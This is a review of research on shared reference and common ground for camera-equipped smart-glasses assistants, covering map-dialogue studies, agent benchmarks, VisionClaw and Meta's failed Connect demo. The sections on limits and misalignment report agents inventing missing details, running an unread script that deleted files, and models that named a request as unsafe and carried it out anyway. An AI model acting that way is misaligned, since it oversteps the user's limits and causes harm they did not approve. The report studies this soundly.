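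In one pair, the giver's map shows two parked vans. The giver says to go to "the parked van", meaning the upper one. The follower's map has only the lower van, so the follower agrees and heads for it. Neither has reason to suspect a misunderstanding until the directions stop making sense.

In an earlier paper, *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) used GPT-5 to label 13,077 referring expressions from these conversations, recording separately what the speaker meant and what the listener understood. One of the researchers checked 504 of the expressions by hand and found at least one labelling error in 28.

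The two people meant the same landmark in 72.1% of cases. Another 26.0% were pending, for example because the speaker was only asking whether the other person had a parked van, or because the listener couldn't find it. In the remaining 1.8%, each had a different landmark in mind. These misunderstandings were more common with the duplicated landmarks (12.0%) than with landmarks that were the same on both maps (0.2%).

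Participants could also lose their agreement about a duplicated landmark. In one conversation, the giver mentioned a "vast meadow", meaning the lower of two, and the follower took it to be the upper one. The giver then accepted the follower's description of where it was, and for a while both meant the upper meadow. Later the giver again used "a vast meadow" for the lower one, and the follower couldn't place it. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, found that 39% of the duplicated landmarks went from agreed back to pending or misunderstood at some point, compared with 10% of the identical ones. An assistant that has settled which oil the wearer means should therefore link the agreement to that particular product, because next week "the olive oil" may mean the other bottle.

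### What the maps changed

In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, a model read part of a conversation with one expression marked, and answered yes or no to whether the two people meant the same landmark. "No" was the right answer for both pending expressions and misunderstandings. The main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model that anyone can download. These are its results when it could read from the start of the conversation to a little past the marked expression:

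| What the model received besides the conversation | Macro-F1 | Matches recognised | Mismatches recognised | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .591 | 59.0% | 67.7% | 51.5% |
| Both maps | .671 | 82.2% | 51.8% | 72.7% |
| Giver's map only | .669 | 87.9% | 43.6% | 79.1% |
| Follower's map only | .650 | 87.2% | 40.8% | 79.4% |
| Lists of the landmarks on each map | .636 | 75.6% | 53.3% | 67.5% |
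| The lists and a description of the differences | .668 | 81.0% | 52.8% | 71.6% |
| Blank images | .407 | 22.0% | 91.0% | 18.4% |
| Maps from an unrelated pair | .402 | 22.2% | 88.4% | 19.3% |

The two middle columns are recall, the share of matches or mismatches that the model identified correctly. F1 combines recall with precision, which for "yes" is the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right:

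F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a model can't score well just by always giving the more common answer.

With both maps, Qwen3-VL-8B's macro-F1 rose from .591 to .671, but its recall of mismatches fell from .677 to .518. The model said "yes" much more often, and it also became somewhat better at telling matches from mismatches. If it had guessed at random, its recall of matches and its recall of mismatches would have added up to about 1, however often it said "yes". They added up to 1.27 without maps and 1.34 with both.

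Most of the mismatches were pending expressions. On the 239 true misunderstandings, such as the parked van, the model was right 47% of the time without maps and 46% with both, a difference that could be due to chance. With only the follower's map, it was right 26% of the time. An assistant with only one view of the scene could also miss such misunderstandings, because "the parked van" seems clear on a map with one van.

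The blank and unrelated maps tested whether pictures of any kind would make the model say "yes". They made "yes" less likely. The written lists had much the same effect as the real maps, so the cause was probably the information about what both people had in front of them, not the pictures themselves. The unrelated maps are a weaker control than the blank ones because they will usually lack the landmark under discussion, which is a reasonable ground for saying "no". Even when the written descriptions of the differences stated which landmark appeared twice on the giver's map, the model recognised only 37% of the misunderstandings.

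Calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If the error is zero, the model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. With both maps, the error was .094 on matches and .403 on mismatches, compared with .263 and .235 without maps. With the maps, the model was therefore often confident and wrong about mismatches.

Li and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence that the maps lead the model to infer agreement where there is none. But some of the contrast comes from separating the cases by their correct answer. Suppose it rains on 72% of days and a forecaster predicts rain every day with 72% confidence. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall, but looks badly overconfident on the dry days. Across all the expressions, maps reduced the model's calibration error from .249 to .174. With maps, the model was still overconfident,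 averaging 91% confidence but 74% accuracy.

Another result fits their explanation better. Reading more of the conversation raised the model's macro-F1 by .152 when it had no maps, but by only .078 when it had both. The model seems to have relied on what the maps showed when it had them, and gained less from what the two people had said to each other.

### How general is the problem?

Li and colleagues tested four other models, all open and small by current standards (2 to 12 billion parameters). Maps made three of them answer "yes" more often and one, Qwen3-VL-4B, less often. One of the three, Gemma-3-12B, still answered "yes" only 23% of the time, and the Gemma models also had trouble reading the hand-drawn maps. All five models had to answer in one word, with no step-by-step reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026.

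Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky tested GPT-5 and two larger open models on 200 expressions from the same conversations, half of them troublesome mentions of duplicated landmarks. GPT-5's F1 was .94 with only the giver's map and about .25 with both maps. The drop is less serious than it looks because the two tasks were different. With the giver's map, the model had to say whether the expression could fit more than one landmark on it, which mostly means noticing that there are two vans, while with both maps it had to say whether the two people meant the same landmark. Even so, GPT-5 sometimes listed the giver's two landmarks in its explanation and then concluded that both people meant the same one.

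The researchers also ran a fairer comparison, in which a model worked out what the expression would mean on each map separately and a program flagged it if the two answers differed. On 13 misunderstandings that the people in the conversations went on to repair, GPT-5 and the smaller Gemma-4-31B each flagged all 13 this way. When they had both maps at once, GPT-5 flagged 12 and Gemma only 5. This count ignores false alarms, so a program that flagged every expression would also have caught all 13. But the method is simple enough for an assistant to use. It could work out which bottle "this" would mean given only what the wearer has probably noticed, then which it would mean given everything on the recording, and check whether the answers match.

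### When the model is one of the speakers

The models in these studies read conversations between other people. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, had them talk to each other instead. In the game PhotoBook, each player has a set of similar photographs and must find out which ones the other player also has. Two copies of the same model played 50 games of three rounds:

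| Players | Points, out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

People sent many short messages and reused the descriptions that had worked. The models wrote long descriptions and took few turns, so they had fewer chances to find out whether the other player had understood.

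GPT-4.1's score also overstates how well its two copies understood each other. A player marks each of three photographs as common or different, so there are only eight possible sets of answers, and in 37% of rounds both players had the same correct answers. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points more in those rounds, out of 6, while people scored less than 0.1 more. The model had been revealing its guesses and copying its partner's, which works only when their correct answers match. When the researchers told it not to share guesses, the difference shrank to about 0.3 points. All three models are now old, but the flaw in the scoring would affect newer ones too.

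Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, paired people with GPT-5.2 in a typed version of the card-ordering task that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher picked them out from 16. Both could ask any question. Pairs of people started at about 80% accuracy and passed 90% by the fourth round, using fewer words each round. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round, partly because the model began to describe baskets in the wrong order.

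In the version most like a wearer with an assistant, a person described the baskets and GPT-5.2 picked them out. These pairs had the lowest accuracy in the first round, didn't improve, and needed the most words and turns. GPT-5.2 constantly asked for confirmation, even when there was no doubt. Where a human matcher would write "got it", the model tended to repeat the whole description of the basket. It had the full conversation history and could ask questions, but it didn't use either to find out what still needed settling.

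The researchers had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies fast. In a few games between two copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, accuracy in the last round was between 92% and 100%, compared with 77% without it. This is only a hint, because there were at most two games per setting, but some of the decline may come from switching reasoning off. Designers of smart glasses face the same choice, because a wearer won't wait long for an answer.

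### Referring back to something settled earlier

People also use common ground long after they have established it. A wearer may ask for "the oil we had before the Greek one", which makes sense only to someone who remembers the order of events. *Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) tests this with IndiRef, a benchmark of 400 questions about two sets of conversations. In one set, two people walk through separate rooms and try to meet. In the other, two people look for differences between two pictures. A question might be about the colour of the sofa in the second house "that I visited", so the model has to keep track of which speaker saw what.

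Some answers are only implied. If someone asks their partner, "Do you see a pink towel in your bathroom?", the partner can infer that the speaker has seen a bathroom with a pink towel. In a check of the IndiRef benchmark, people answered 87.5% of the questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered about a third correctly, even when given the whole conversation. A common error was to merge what the two speakers had said.

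An assistant can't reread a year of conversation before every answer, so it needs a shorter record. The researchers compared several, all with the same model. Each figure is the average of four types of question:

| What Llama 3.1 8B used | Rooms | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 33.5% | 30.5% |
| A summary | 24.3% | 17.5% |
| Three excerpts found by keyword search | 21.0% | 4.5% |
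| A structured record of objects, relations and events | 30.5% | 16.5% |
| The whole conversation, with examples and advice in the prompt | 50.5% | 47.5% |
| The whole conversation, after reinforcement learning | 52.0% | 49.0% |

The structured record includes who mentioned each object, how it relates to other objects, and when each event happened. With this record, accuracy fell slightly in the conversations about rooms but by almost half in those about pictures, where the two pictures were so alike that the model often combined them into one.

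The last row shows the effect of training. Since there were few suitable conversations to learn from, a program built imaginary places, sent two characters through them and logged what each one saw. A language model turned the logs into dialogue and wrote about 600 questions whose answers were already known from the program. Reinforcement learning then trained Llama on these questions by rewarding each correct answer. Llama's accuracy rose by about 18 points on both sets, even though the one about pictures looked nothing like the training material. But examples and advice in the prompt gave nearly the same gain without any training.

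Training the model to write better records failed. Accuracy on the rooms dropped from 30.5% to 21% when the model had to keep to the structured format, and to 4% when it could choose its own. Training rewarded only the final answer, which a separate step produced from the record, so the model could be rewarded for a poor record or get nothing for a good one that the step misread.

### Recording who has accepted what

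A record for a wearable assistant would also need to show whether the wearer has accepted something. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that kept such a record for groups of four people building with Lego bricks. Three directors each saw a different side of the target structure and told a builder what to do. The program assumed that people believe what they see, do and say. Once at least two people accepted a statement such as "the green brick is on the red one", the program added it to their common ground. If someone expressed doubt, the program removed that person from the group that shared the belief, and if someone denied the statement, it deleted the entry.

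An engineer can read this record and see why each entry is there, but it wasn't especially accurate. The researchers measured how much the structure it implied overlapped with what the group had built, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rules scored .37 for the finished structure. Language models given the same annotations scored .67 (Qwen3-4B), .47 (Llama 3.2 3B) and .25 (GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 filling in where it left gaps). People had also labelled the speech, gestures and brick positions by hand, and an assistant would have to do that labelling itself.

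*A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) also proposes giving the listener an open record and a way to retract a commitment. The vast meadow example shows why this matters.

### Drawing what was said

Written records tend to blur similar things together. In one conversation about rooms, a speaker mentioned a bathroom with a red rug and, much later, one with a yellow rug and a red tub. A written summary mixed them up, and the model gave the wrong colour for the rug. Mohapatra, Romary and colleagues (2026), in *Using Machine Mental Imagery for Representing Common Ground in Situated Dialogue*, tried storing pictures instead. Their system works through the conversation one remark at a time:

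1. It decides whether the remark describes a new scene, changes the current one or adds nothing to draw.
2. If there is something to draw, it makes three simple sketches and keeps the one that matches the most facts.
3. It outlines confirmed objects in black, objects whose position is unknown in red, and its own assumptions in blue.
4. It stores links between scenes, such as "the office is north of the kitchen", as text.

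The system keeps a separate series of sketches for each speaker. In one conversation, a speaker asked whether their partner's basement had a white staircase, and the partner described a brown one. The written summary recorded "brown" as a correction and lost the white staircase, while the sketches kept both staircases.

On the 200 IndiRef questions about rooms, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 18% correctly when given the full conversation, 39.5% with written scene summaries, 44% with sketches and 54.5% with both summaries and sketches. The difference between summaries and sketches is only nine questions, so it may be due to chance, but combining them gave a larger gain. With sketches, the model did badly on questions about how rooms connect. Sketches also can't easily show that something is absent. When one speaker said "It's not yellow?", implying that their own room was yellow, the system drew nothing,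 so the information was lost.

The 18% is a low baseline. QwQ-32B, a text model of similar size, scored 37.5% when given the full conversation, and the much smaller Llama scored 50.5% with a better prompt, although a different model graded Llama's answers. Stored sketches are therefore most promising for histories too long to reread, but these conversations were short enough to fit in a model's input.

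### From maps to a kitchen

A wearable assistant talking to its wearer has an easier job in one respect than the models in the MapTask studies, which had to work out what two other people each had in mind. The assistant has access to its own choice of bottle, so it only has to estimate which one the wearer means. It can also see much of what the wearer sees, and groceries have names, unlike the 12 baskets. But when the wearer is talking to someone else, the assistant is an overhearer like the models, and it may record two oils on video without determining whether both people mean the same one.

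A clarifying question could settle many of these cases, but a model that only reads transcripts can't ask one. The experiment with the baskets suggests that being able to ask isn't enough, because GPT-5.2 asked often and it helped little. When there are two olive oils, "the cheap one or the Greek one?" is a better question than "the olive oil?" because the answer would identify the bottle. To ask the better question, the assistant has to notice that both bottles fit the name, and Qwen3-VL-8B often missed this kind of ambiguity with the parked vans.

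The MapTask may also exaggerate how often trouble arises, since its designers put a duplicated landmark on every pair of maps. Even there, only 1.8% of expressions led to a misunderstanding. But the giver and follower kept talking about the same landmarks for several minutes, so if they had different vans in mind, the directions soon stopped making sense. A wearer who orders oil may not mention it again until the delivery arrives, so a mistake could go unnoticed until then.

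## How does a misread scene lead to a wrong action?

A wearer who opens the parcel and finds vinegar instead of oil can't tell from the bottle what went wrong. The assistant may have misread the video, misunderstood the request, or got both right and then clicked on the wrong product. Several steps lie between the camera and the parcel:

recording → referent → act and goal → limits → action

Each step relies on the result of the one before it. Once the assistant has settled on the vinegar, it may find the usual shop, the right size and a fair price, and still order something the wearer doesn't want. The later steps rarely expose the mistake, because a shop's page for vinegar looks just as normal as its page for oil.

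The order is a misaligned action if the wearer would have stopped it had they known about it, whichever step caused it. The cause still matters for preventing the next one. If the assistant identified the oil correctly and then ordered twelve bottles, for example, a better camera won't fix the problem.

### The second sauce

*Ego2Web* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could use what a first-person video shows to complete a task on a live website. The benchmark pairs 500 tasks with videos from Ego4D. A vision-language model described each video in five-second pieces, and GPT-5 used the descriptions to write tasks for sites such as Amazon, YouTube and Wikipedia. People then checked that each task was possible and depended on the video. In one task, the agent has to search both Amazon and eBay for a toaster in the same colour as the one in the video, and say which site is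 cheaper.

In another case, a video shows a shopper picking up several sauces, and the agent has to open Walmart's page for the second one and report the package size. The agent lost track of the order and wrongly chose a mustard. It found a page for a 20-ounce bottle of that mustard, but the site kept failing, and the agent said in its final answer that it couldn't confirm the size. It expressed no doubt about having chosen the right sauce. Unlike the website failures, its mistake about the video had produced no error message or other sign that something was wrong.

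Three people judged each attempt, and the majority decided whether it had succeeded:

| Agent | How it received the video | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use with Gemini 3 Flash | Video | 58.6% |
| Browser Use with GPT-4.1 | Selected frames | 44.4% |
| SeeAct | Selected frames | 34.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written description | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Written description | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Written description | 26.4% |

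These results date from March 2026, and newer models may do much better. They also don't reliably show which model was best, because the agents didn't all receive the same input. When Yu and colleagues gave the Gemini 3 Flash agent a detailed written description instead of the video, its success rate fell from 48.2% to 23.6%, and with neither it was 4.4%. An automatic judge scored this comparison, more strictly than people had. On shopping tasks, the three figures were 38.2%, 13.0% and 2.6%. A description may leave out the one detail that a later request depends on, such as which jar the shopper picked up second.

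The researchers also sampled 50 examples to see why the best agent failed. In 36% of the failures it had identified the wrong object, and in 18% it had confused the order of events or misread an action, so more than half of the failures began with the video. In another 16% the agent had the right object but couldn't find the information online. In 12% it accepted something similar to what the task required, the kind of error that would give the wearer the right brand of oil in the wrong size.

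Ego2Web's instructions identify objects more explicitly than most wearers would. In one, the agent must find the second boxed snack bar that the shopper picks up, which a wearer would just call "this".

### The right cabbage and the wrong act

Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *VAGUEBENCH*, studied what happens when instructions get shorter. They tested embodied agents, programs that plan and carry out physical tasks, in a simulated home. Each of the 1,303 items pairs a full instruction with a shorter one that is supposed to mean the same thing. The researchers removed four kinds of information:

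- details of the object, such as its attributes or how many there are
- details of the method, so that "heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread"
- details of the place, so that a cup that belonged on the counter next to the microwave only had to go next to the microwave
- things the agent could remember or work out, so that "put the cup back into the fridge" became "put the cup back"

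When the full instruction told the agent to wash a cabbage in the sink and put it on the counter, the agent did so. When the instruction left out the sink, the agent still picked the cabbage but tried to use the tap instead of the sink. It had the right object and a reasonable idea of the goal but took the wrong action.

In another case, the agent's plan was sound, but it carried out the last step in the wrong place. The full instruction was to cook a tomato in the microwave and put it on the counter by the sink, and the shorter one was to cook the tomato and place it by the sink. Given the shorter one, the agent cooked the tomato and then put it down, but not in the intended spot. A shopping assistant could fail in the same way by ordering the right oil in the right size but sending it to the address where the wearer spent last summer.

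All six agents completed fewer tasks with the shorter instructions:

| Agent | Full instructions | Shorter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5% | 28.4% |
| ProgPrompt, which writes its plan as a program | 40.8% | 35.2% |
| InternVL-3-78B | 38.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.4% | 29.9% |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and acting | 31.0% | 25.9% |

The average loss was eight points, or about a fifth of the tasks the agents had been able to do. Some of the loss came from agents that produced no plan, which happened in about 12% of tasks with full instructions and 18% with shorter ones. In a kitchen, producing no plan would be the least harmful failure, since the agent wouldn't order anything.

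Indirect references, the change closest to saying "this", were among the most damaging, cutting the agent's success rate from 33% to 13%. Leaving out an object's location did less harm, probably because the agent could look for it. Losses grew from 12% of the original success rate when the researchers removed one kind of information to 40% when they removed four or more.

The models are all old, but Qu and colleagues doubt that larger ones would solve the problem. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, shortening the instructions reduced the smallest model's success rate by 4% and the largest model's by 35%. However, the smallest had completed only 1.9% of tasks with the full instructions, so its rate had little room to fall. The largest model still did better with the shorter instructions (28.4%) than the middle one did with the full ones (26.2%).

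The effect also appeared on a real robot arm controlled by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. When the instruction described two earphones and the red and blue cubes they were on, the arm put the earphones on the table in five of ten attempts. When the instruction was only to put the earphones on the table, the arm succeeded once. In a larger set of 270 trials, success fell from 78% to 46%.

Three annotators all had to agree, without seeing each other's answers, that the shorter instructions meant the same as the longer ones. But "cook the tomato" seems to allow a frying pan, and "by the sink" seems to allow either side. An agent that chose one of these readings could fail the task while doing something a reasonable person might have done. The benchmark therefore probably counts some acceptable readings as failures, along with real misunderstandings. A wearer would object to a different reading only if they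 had meant a particular one, as they usually do with a delivery address.

### Limits nobody mentioned

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) found that agents often fill gaps in a request with their own assumptions. They tested nine models as computer-use agents, which operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. Each of the 90 tasks led the agent to harmful or private material, left out necessary details, or set a contradictory or impossible goal. The researchers call the tendency to pursue a goal despite such problems "blind goal-directedness".

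In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies up a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without opening it, and the script deleted all the files. In other tasks, agents made up email addresses and money transfer amounts. They also overlooked options that were already set, such as permission levels and subscriptions. If a shop's page has monthly delivery already ticked and an agent orders one bottle of oil without unticking it, the agent has exceeded the wearer's limits, even if the oil and the price are right.

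When details were missing, the models set out to do something undesirable in 74% of tasks on average and completed it in 43%. Across all three kinds of trap, they set out to do so in 81% of tasks and completed it in 41%. The rates varied by model. When details were missing, Claude Opus 4 set out to act on an unsupported assumption in 57% of tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 87%.

These figures are a poor guide to how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier. The results do show that a capable agent may invent a missing detail and carry on without mentioning it.

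Qu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-72B to concentrate on the object and its final state and not to infer missing details. Its success rate rose from 28% to about 35% with the shorter instructions but fell from 44% to 40% with the full ones. A shopping assistant can't follow such a rule strictly, because "order more of this" leaves so much unsaid. If it has to assume a price limit, one taken from the wearer's last order at least has a basis the wearer would recognise, unlike an invented amount.

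### One wake phrase and a building full of glasses

An assistant can also act on words meant for someone else. This happened on a large scale at Meta Connect, Meta's annual conference, in September 2025. The chef Jack Mancuso was demonstrating Live AI, a mode in which the glasses send the assistant continuous video and the wearer doesn't have to repeat the wake phrase.

The assistant began by remarking on the soy sauce in front of Mancuso. He asked for help with a Korean-inspired steak sauce, and then asked what to do first. He hadn't started the sauce, but the assistant told him that he had "already combined the base ingredients" and should now grate a pear, according to the transcript in Mediaite's *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Live Demo Implodes During Keynote at Meta Conference*. When he repeated the question, the assistant repeated its answer. Mancuso handed the presentation back to Mark Zuckerberg,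 Meta's chief executive, and both blamed the Wi-Fi, Fortune (2025) reported.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different cause, reported in UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025). The loudspeakers had carried Mancuso's wake phrase through the venue, starting Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had routed the building's Live AI traffic to a development server to keep the demonstration separate from other users, and the glasses overloaded that server. "We DDoS'd ourselves," Bosworth said in remarks quoted by TechRadar, comparing the accident to an attack that floods a server with traffic. The rehearsal had gone well, but there were far fewer glasses in the building then.

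Each of those other pairs treated Mancuso's words as if its own wearer had spoken them. In a kitchen, a television or a visitor could have the same effect. UploadVR points out that Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri could restrict sensitive commands to a voice they recognised, and that Meta AI couldn't at the time. Voice recognition would keep the visitor from ordering oil, but it wouldn't help when the wearer asks a partner to buy more, because the assistant would recognise the wearer's voice. Writing in view of the camera can cause a similar mistake if the assistant takes it for a command.

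An overloaded server could explain a slow or missing answer, but it doesn't as easily account for the assistant describing a sauce that didn't exist. UploadVR says Bosworth didn't explain this, and speculates that the server may have returned stored answers from a rehearsal or that Meta had partly faked the demonstration. If the answers did come from a rehearsal, they would have been right for an earlier scene in which somebody had mixed the ingredients.

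### VisionClaw: glasses that act

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VisionClaw*, connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to an agent that could use a web browser, email, a calendar and household devices. A request passes through it in four steps:

1. The glasses send sound and video to a phone app, which passes on the sound and about one compressed frame per second to Gemini Live, Google's model for spoken conversation.
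2. Gemini answers the wearer aloud. If the request calls for an action, it writes a short task, such as "add eggs to my shopping list".
3. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, carries out the task, for example by searching Amazon and putting a product in the cart.
4. OpenClaw reports the result to Gemini, which tells the wearer.

The model that watches the scene sends an instruction to a different program, which carries it out. If Gemini writes only "order olive oil", OpenClaw has to choose the brand and size, even if the label was clear in the video.

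Twelve people tried VisionClaw and two partial versions of it on four tasks. One version was the same agent on a phone, with no camera, so participants had to describe everything. The other was the glasses and Gemini without an agent, so participants had to finish each task by hand.

| Task | VisionClaw | Agent on a phone | Glasses without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a note from a printed receipt | 102 s, 7 of 12 correct | 128 s, 12 of 12 | 149 s, 12 of 12 |
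| Draft an email to the author of a printed paper | 106 s, 10 of 12 | 131 s, 8 of 12 | 216 s, 12 of 12 |
| Look up a book and add it to the cart if its rating is above 4.5 | 93 s, 12 of 12 | 101 s, 11 of 12 | 89 s, 11 of 12 |
| Control a smart light | 41 s, 12 of 12 | 32 s, 12 of 12 | 86 s, 12 of 12 |

Across the four tasks, VisionClaw took 13% less time in total than the phone agent and 37% less than the glasses without an agent, but it wasn't the fastest on every task. A camera saves no time in turning on a light, for example, because anyone can tell a phone to do that. With only 12 participants, the time differences between VisionClaw and the phone agent on individual tasks could have been due to chance.

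The book task is the closest to "order more of this", and VisionClaw got it right every time. But a book cover shows the title in large print, and a wrong book in the cart costs nothing until somebody pays. VisionClaw often misread the small print on receipts, and five of the 12 receipt notes had serious errors. With the phone agent, participants supplied the contents themselves, and with the glasses alone they finished the note by hand, so they had more chances to catch a wrong total. VisionClaw may have saved some time that people would otherwise have spent noticing mistakes.

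Participants rated their confidence that the system had done the tasks correctly at about 5 out of 7 for all three versions. VisionClaw completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 98% for the glasses without an agent. That difference could be due to chance, but participants showed no sign of trusting VisionClaw less where it made more errors. One did say that "you will always have to double check".

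Four of the researchers also used VisionClaw in daily life, for an average of about 14 days each. They made 555 requests, and roughly a fifth were about shopping. They often held up a product and asked the assistant to add it to their Amazon cart. Once, it pointed out that the item was already there.

Without a screen, users who had helped to build the system had trouble telling whether a task was still running or had failed silently. One described giving a command as a "lottery" because nothing indicated in advance whether it would work. They were happy to delegate minor tasks but still checked purchases and important emails on a screen. Users who hadn't helped to build the system might be less patient with it or less aware of when to check.

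### When the scene has changed

VisionClaw's median response took 12.2 seconds, or 15.5 seconds when it used a browser. During that time, a partner may find a full bottle of oil in the cupboard.

In one case from the daily-life study, a researcher asked about a printed paper without realising that it had moved out of view. The system used earlier frames and did what the researcher wanted. A program that used only the current frame would have failed or acted on whatever had taken the paper's place.

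Using old frames worked because a paper's title doesn't change after the paper leaves the picture. An old frame is much weaker evidence of how much oil is left or which bottle the wearer is holding. If the wearer has put the oil away and is now holding up the vinegar, an assistant that relies on the earlier frame will order oil. It needs to track when it captured each frame and check whether the fact it is relying on could have changed since.

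Zhang and colleagues note that an assistant's false memory can also affect the wearer long after the moment that caused it. If an assistant misreads one frame and stores "the wearer uses this vinegar every week", it may repeat the mistake later, even when the picture is clear.

### Sorting the failures

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Co-Pilot*, built an assistant for smart glasses in which a language model chooses among specialised tools, such as a nutrition database, a calendar or a chess program. It completed 98.5% of simple requests. They inspected a set of failures and found that most were of four kinds:

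- **Perception:** the system misread the state of a game board or mislocated an object in a cluttered scene.
- **Intent:** the language model read too much into the context and chose the wrong tool, or misunderstood a word such as "this".
- **Tools:** a call to a tool lacked some necessary information, or the tool returned something unexpected.
- **Memory:** the system's compressed record of the past left out an event that mattered.

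Errors of perception and intent were the most common, especially in poor light or when the wearer's head moved quickly. The paper gives no percentages to compare with Ego2Web's, but both studies found that many failures began before the agent had used a tool or a website.

Egocentric Co-Pilot checks the details of each tool call against a fixed format and cancels the call if they don't match. This would stop an order for "some" bottles where the shop requires a number, but not a mistaken order for 12 bottles, because 12 is a valid number. The system must also ask for confirmation before any action with side effects, such as changing a calendar entry. In the experiments on glasses, the researchers allowed only tools that couldn't control outside accounts, so a misread scene could produce a wrong answer but not a wrong purchase.

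### Mistake or misalignment?

A well-aligned assistant can still take a misaligned action. If it misreads a smudged oil label as "vinegar" and orders vinegar, it has tried to do what the wearer asked, and a clearer picture would have prevented the error. If it recognises that the order is probably wrong and places it anyway, it makes sense to call that misalignment, because the fault lies in what the assistant does with its information, which a clearer picture wouldn't fix.

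One test is whether the agent continued despite evidence of its error. By this test, the agent that chose the mustard made a mistake of perception, because it had confused the order of events and nothing it later saw on Walmart's site contradicted its choice.

Some agents in the study by Shayegani and colleagues recognized that a request was unsafe but carried it out anyway. In one task, a user asked the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that this was insecure, recommended a setting that gave access only to the owner, and then opened the files to everyone. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a request to set aside 20,000 GB on a 54 GB disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but went ahead because the user had asked for it.

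The two scripts are a harder case. An agent that runs one without reading it has no evidence that the script will delete the files, but only because the agent didn't look. A person who did this at work would probably be blamed, since checking would have taken seconds. A wearable assistant is in a similar position when it can read only half of a label but could ask the wearer to turn the bottle.

The models may have failed partly because they didn't recognise that anything was wrong, but Shayegani and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to pause before each step and reflect on the context, its rate of blind goal-directedness fell from 63% to 21%, so it must have been able to spot many of the problems it had previously ignored. However, every task in the benchmark contained a trap, so the results don't show whether the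 same instruction would also make the agent balk at ordinary requests.

Outcomes alone aren't enough to apply the test. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, tried to do something undesirable in 89% of tasks but succeeded in only 18%, because it wasn't good at operating a computer. Judged only by outcomes, it would look safer than Claude Opus 4, which completed undesirable actions in 39%.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence when it states the problem, as o4-mini's did. When it doesn't, the model may have missed the problem or just not mentioned it. An engineer can learn more by replaying the request with the missing fact written out. Suppose an assistant orders oil although there is a full bottle behind the toaster. If adding "there is a full bottle behind the toaster" to the input makes the assistant stop and mention the bottle, it had probably failed to see or recognise it. If it places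 the same order, the error occurred at a later step.

Meta hasn't disclosed enough to apply this test to the Connect demonstration. Mancuso repeated his question, which was a strong hint that the answer had been wrong, and the unmixed ingredients were in front of the camera. An assistant that received both signals and ignored them would fail the test. But if the overloaded server was returning stored answers, the model may never have received the new frames or the repeated question. An engineer could distinguish these cases only with a record of which frames reached the model, what it wrote in response and what the glasses played to the wearer.

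## When should an assistant act, ask or stay silent?

Asking "the oil or the vinegar?" before every order would prevent many wrong parcels, but a smart glasses wearer who has to answer a question each time may find it easier to use a phone. An assistant can compare its options by expected loss, which is the harm a mistake would do multiplied by the chance of making it, plus any trouble the option itself causes. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied this approach to LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings and had to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing.

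In the three-bottle example, the assistant gave the oil a probability of 0.5, the vinegar 0.4 and the soy sauce 0.1. Suppose a wrong purchase costs the wearer 10 points of trouble, a wrong entry on a shopping list costs 1.5, and answering a question costs 1. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Option | Chance of a mistake | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the oil | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
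| Add the oil to a list | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Ask which bottle | 0 | – | 1 |

The assistant should ask before it buys anything. But if this wearer uses "order" to mean "put it on the list", the assistant should add the oil without asking, even though it is just as unsure which bottle they mean.

In general, the assistant should act without asking when

(1 − p) × L < c

where p is the probability that its best guess is right, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the cost of a question. With these numbers, it needs to be more than 90% sure to buy something, but only 33% sure to add it to a list. A single confidence threshold can't suit both. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise such thresholds because designers have to retune them for each task.

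Their method instead estimates what each possible question would gain:

net value = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of asking

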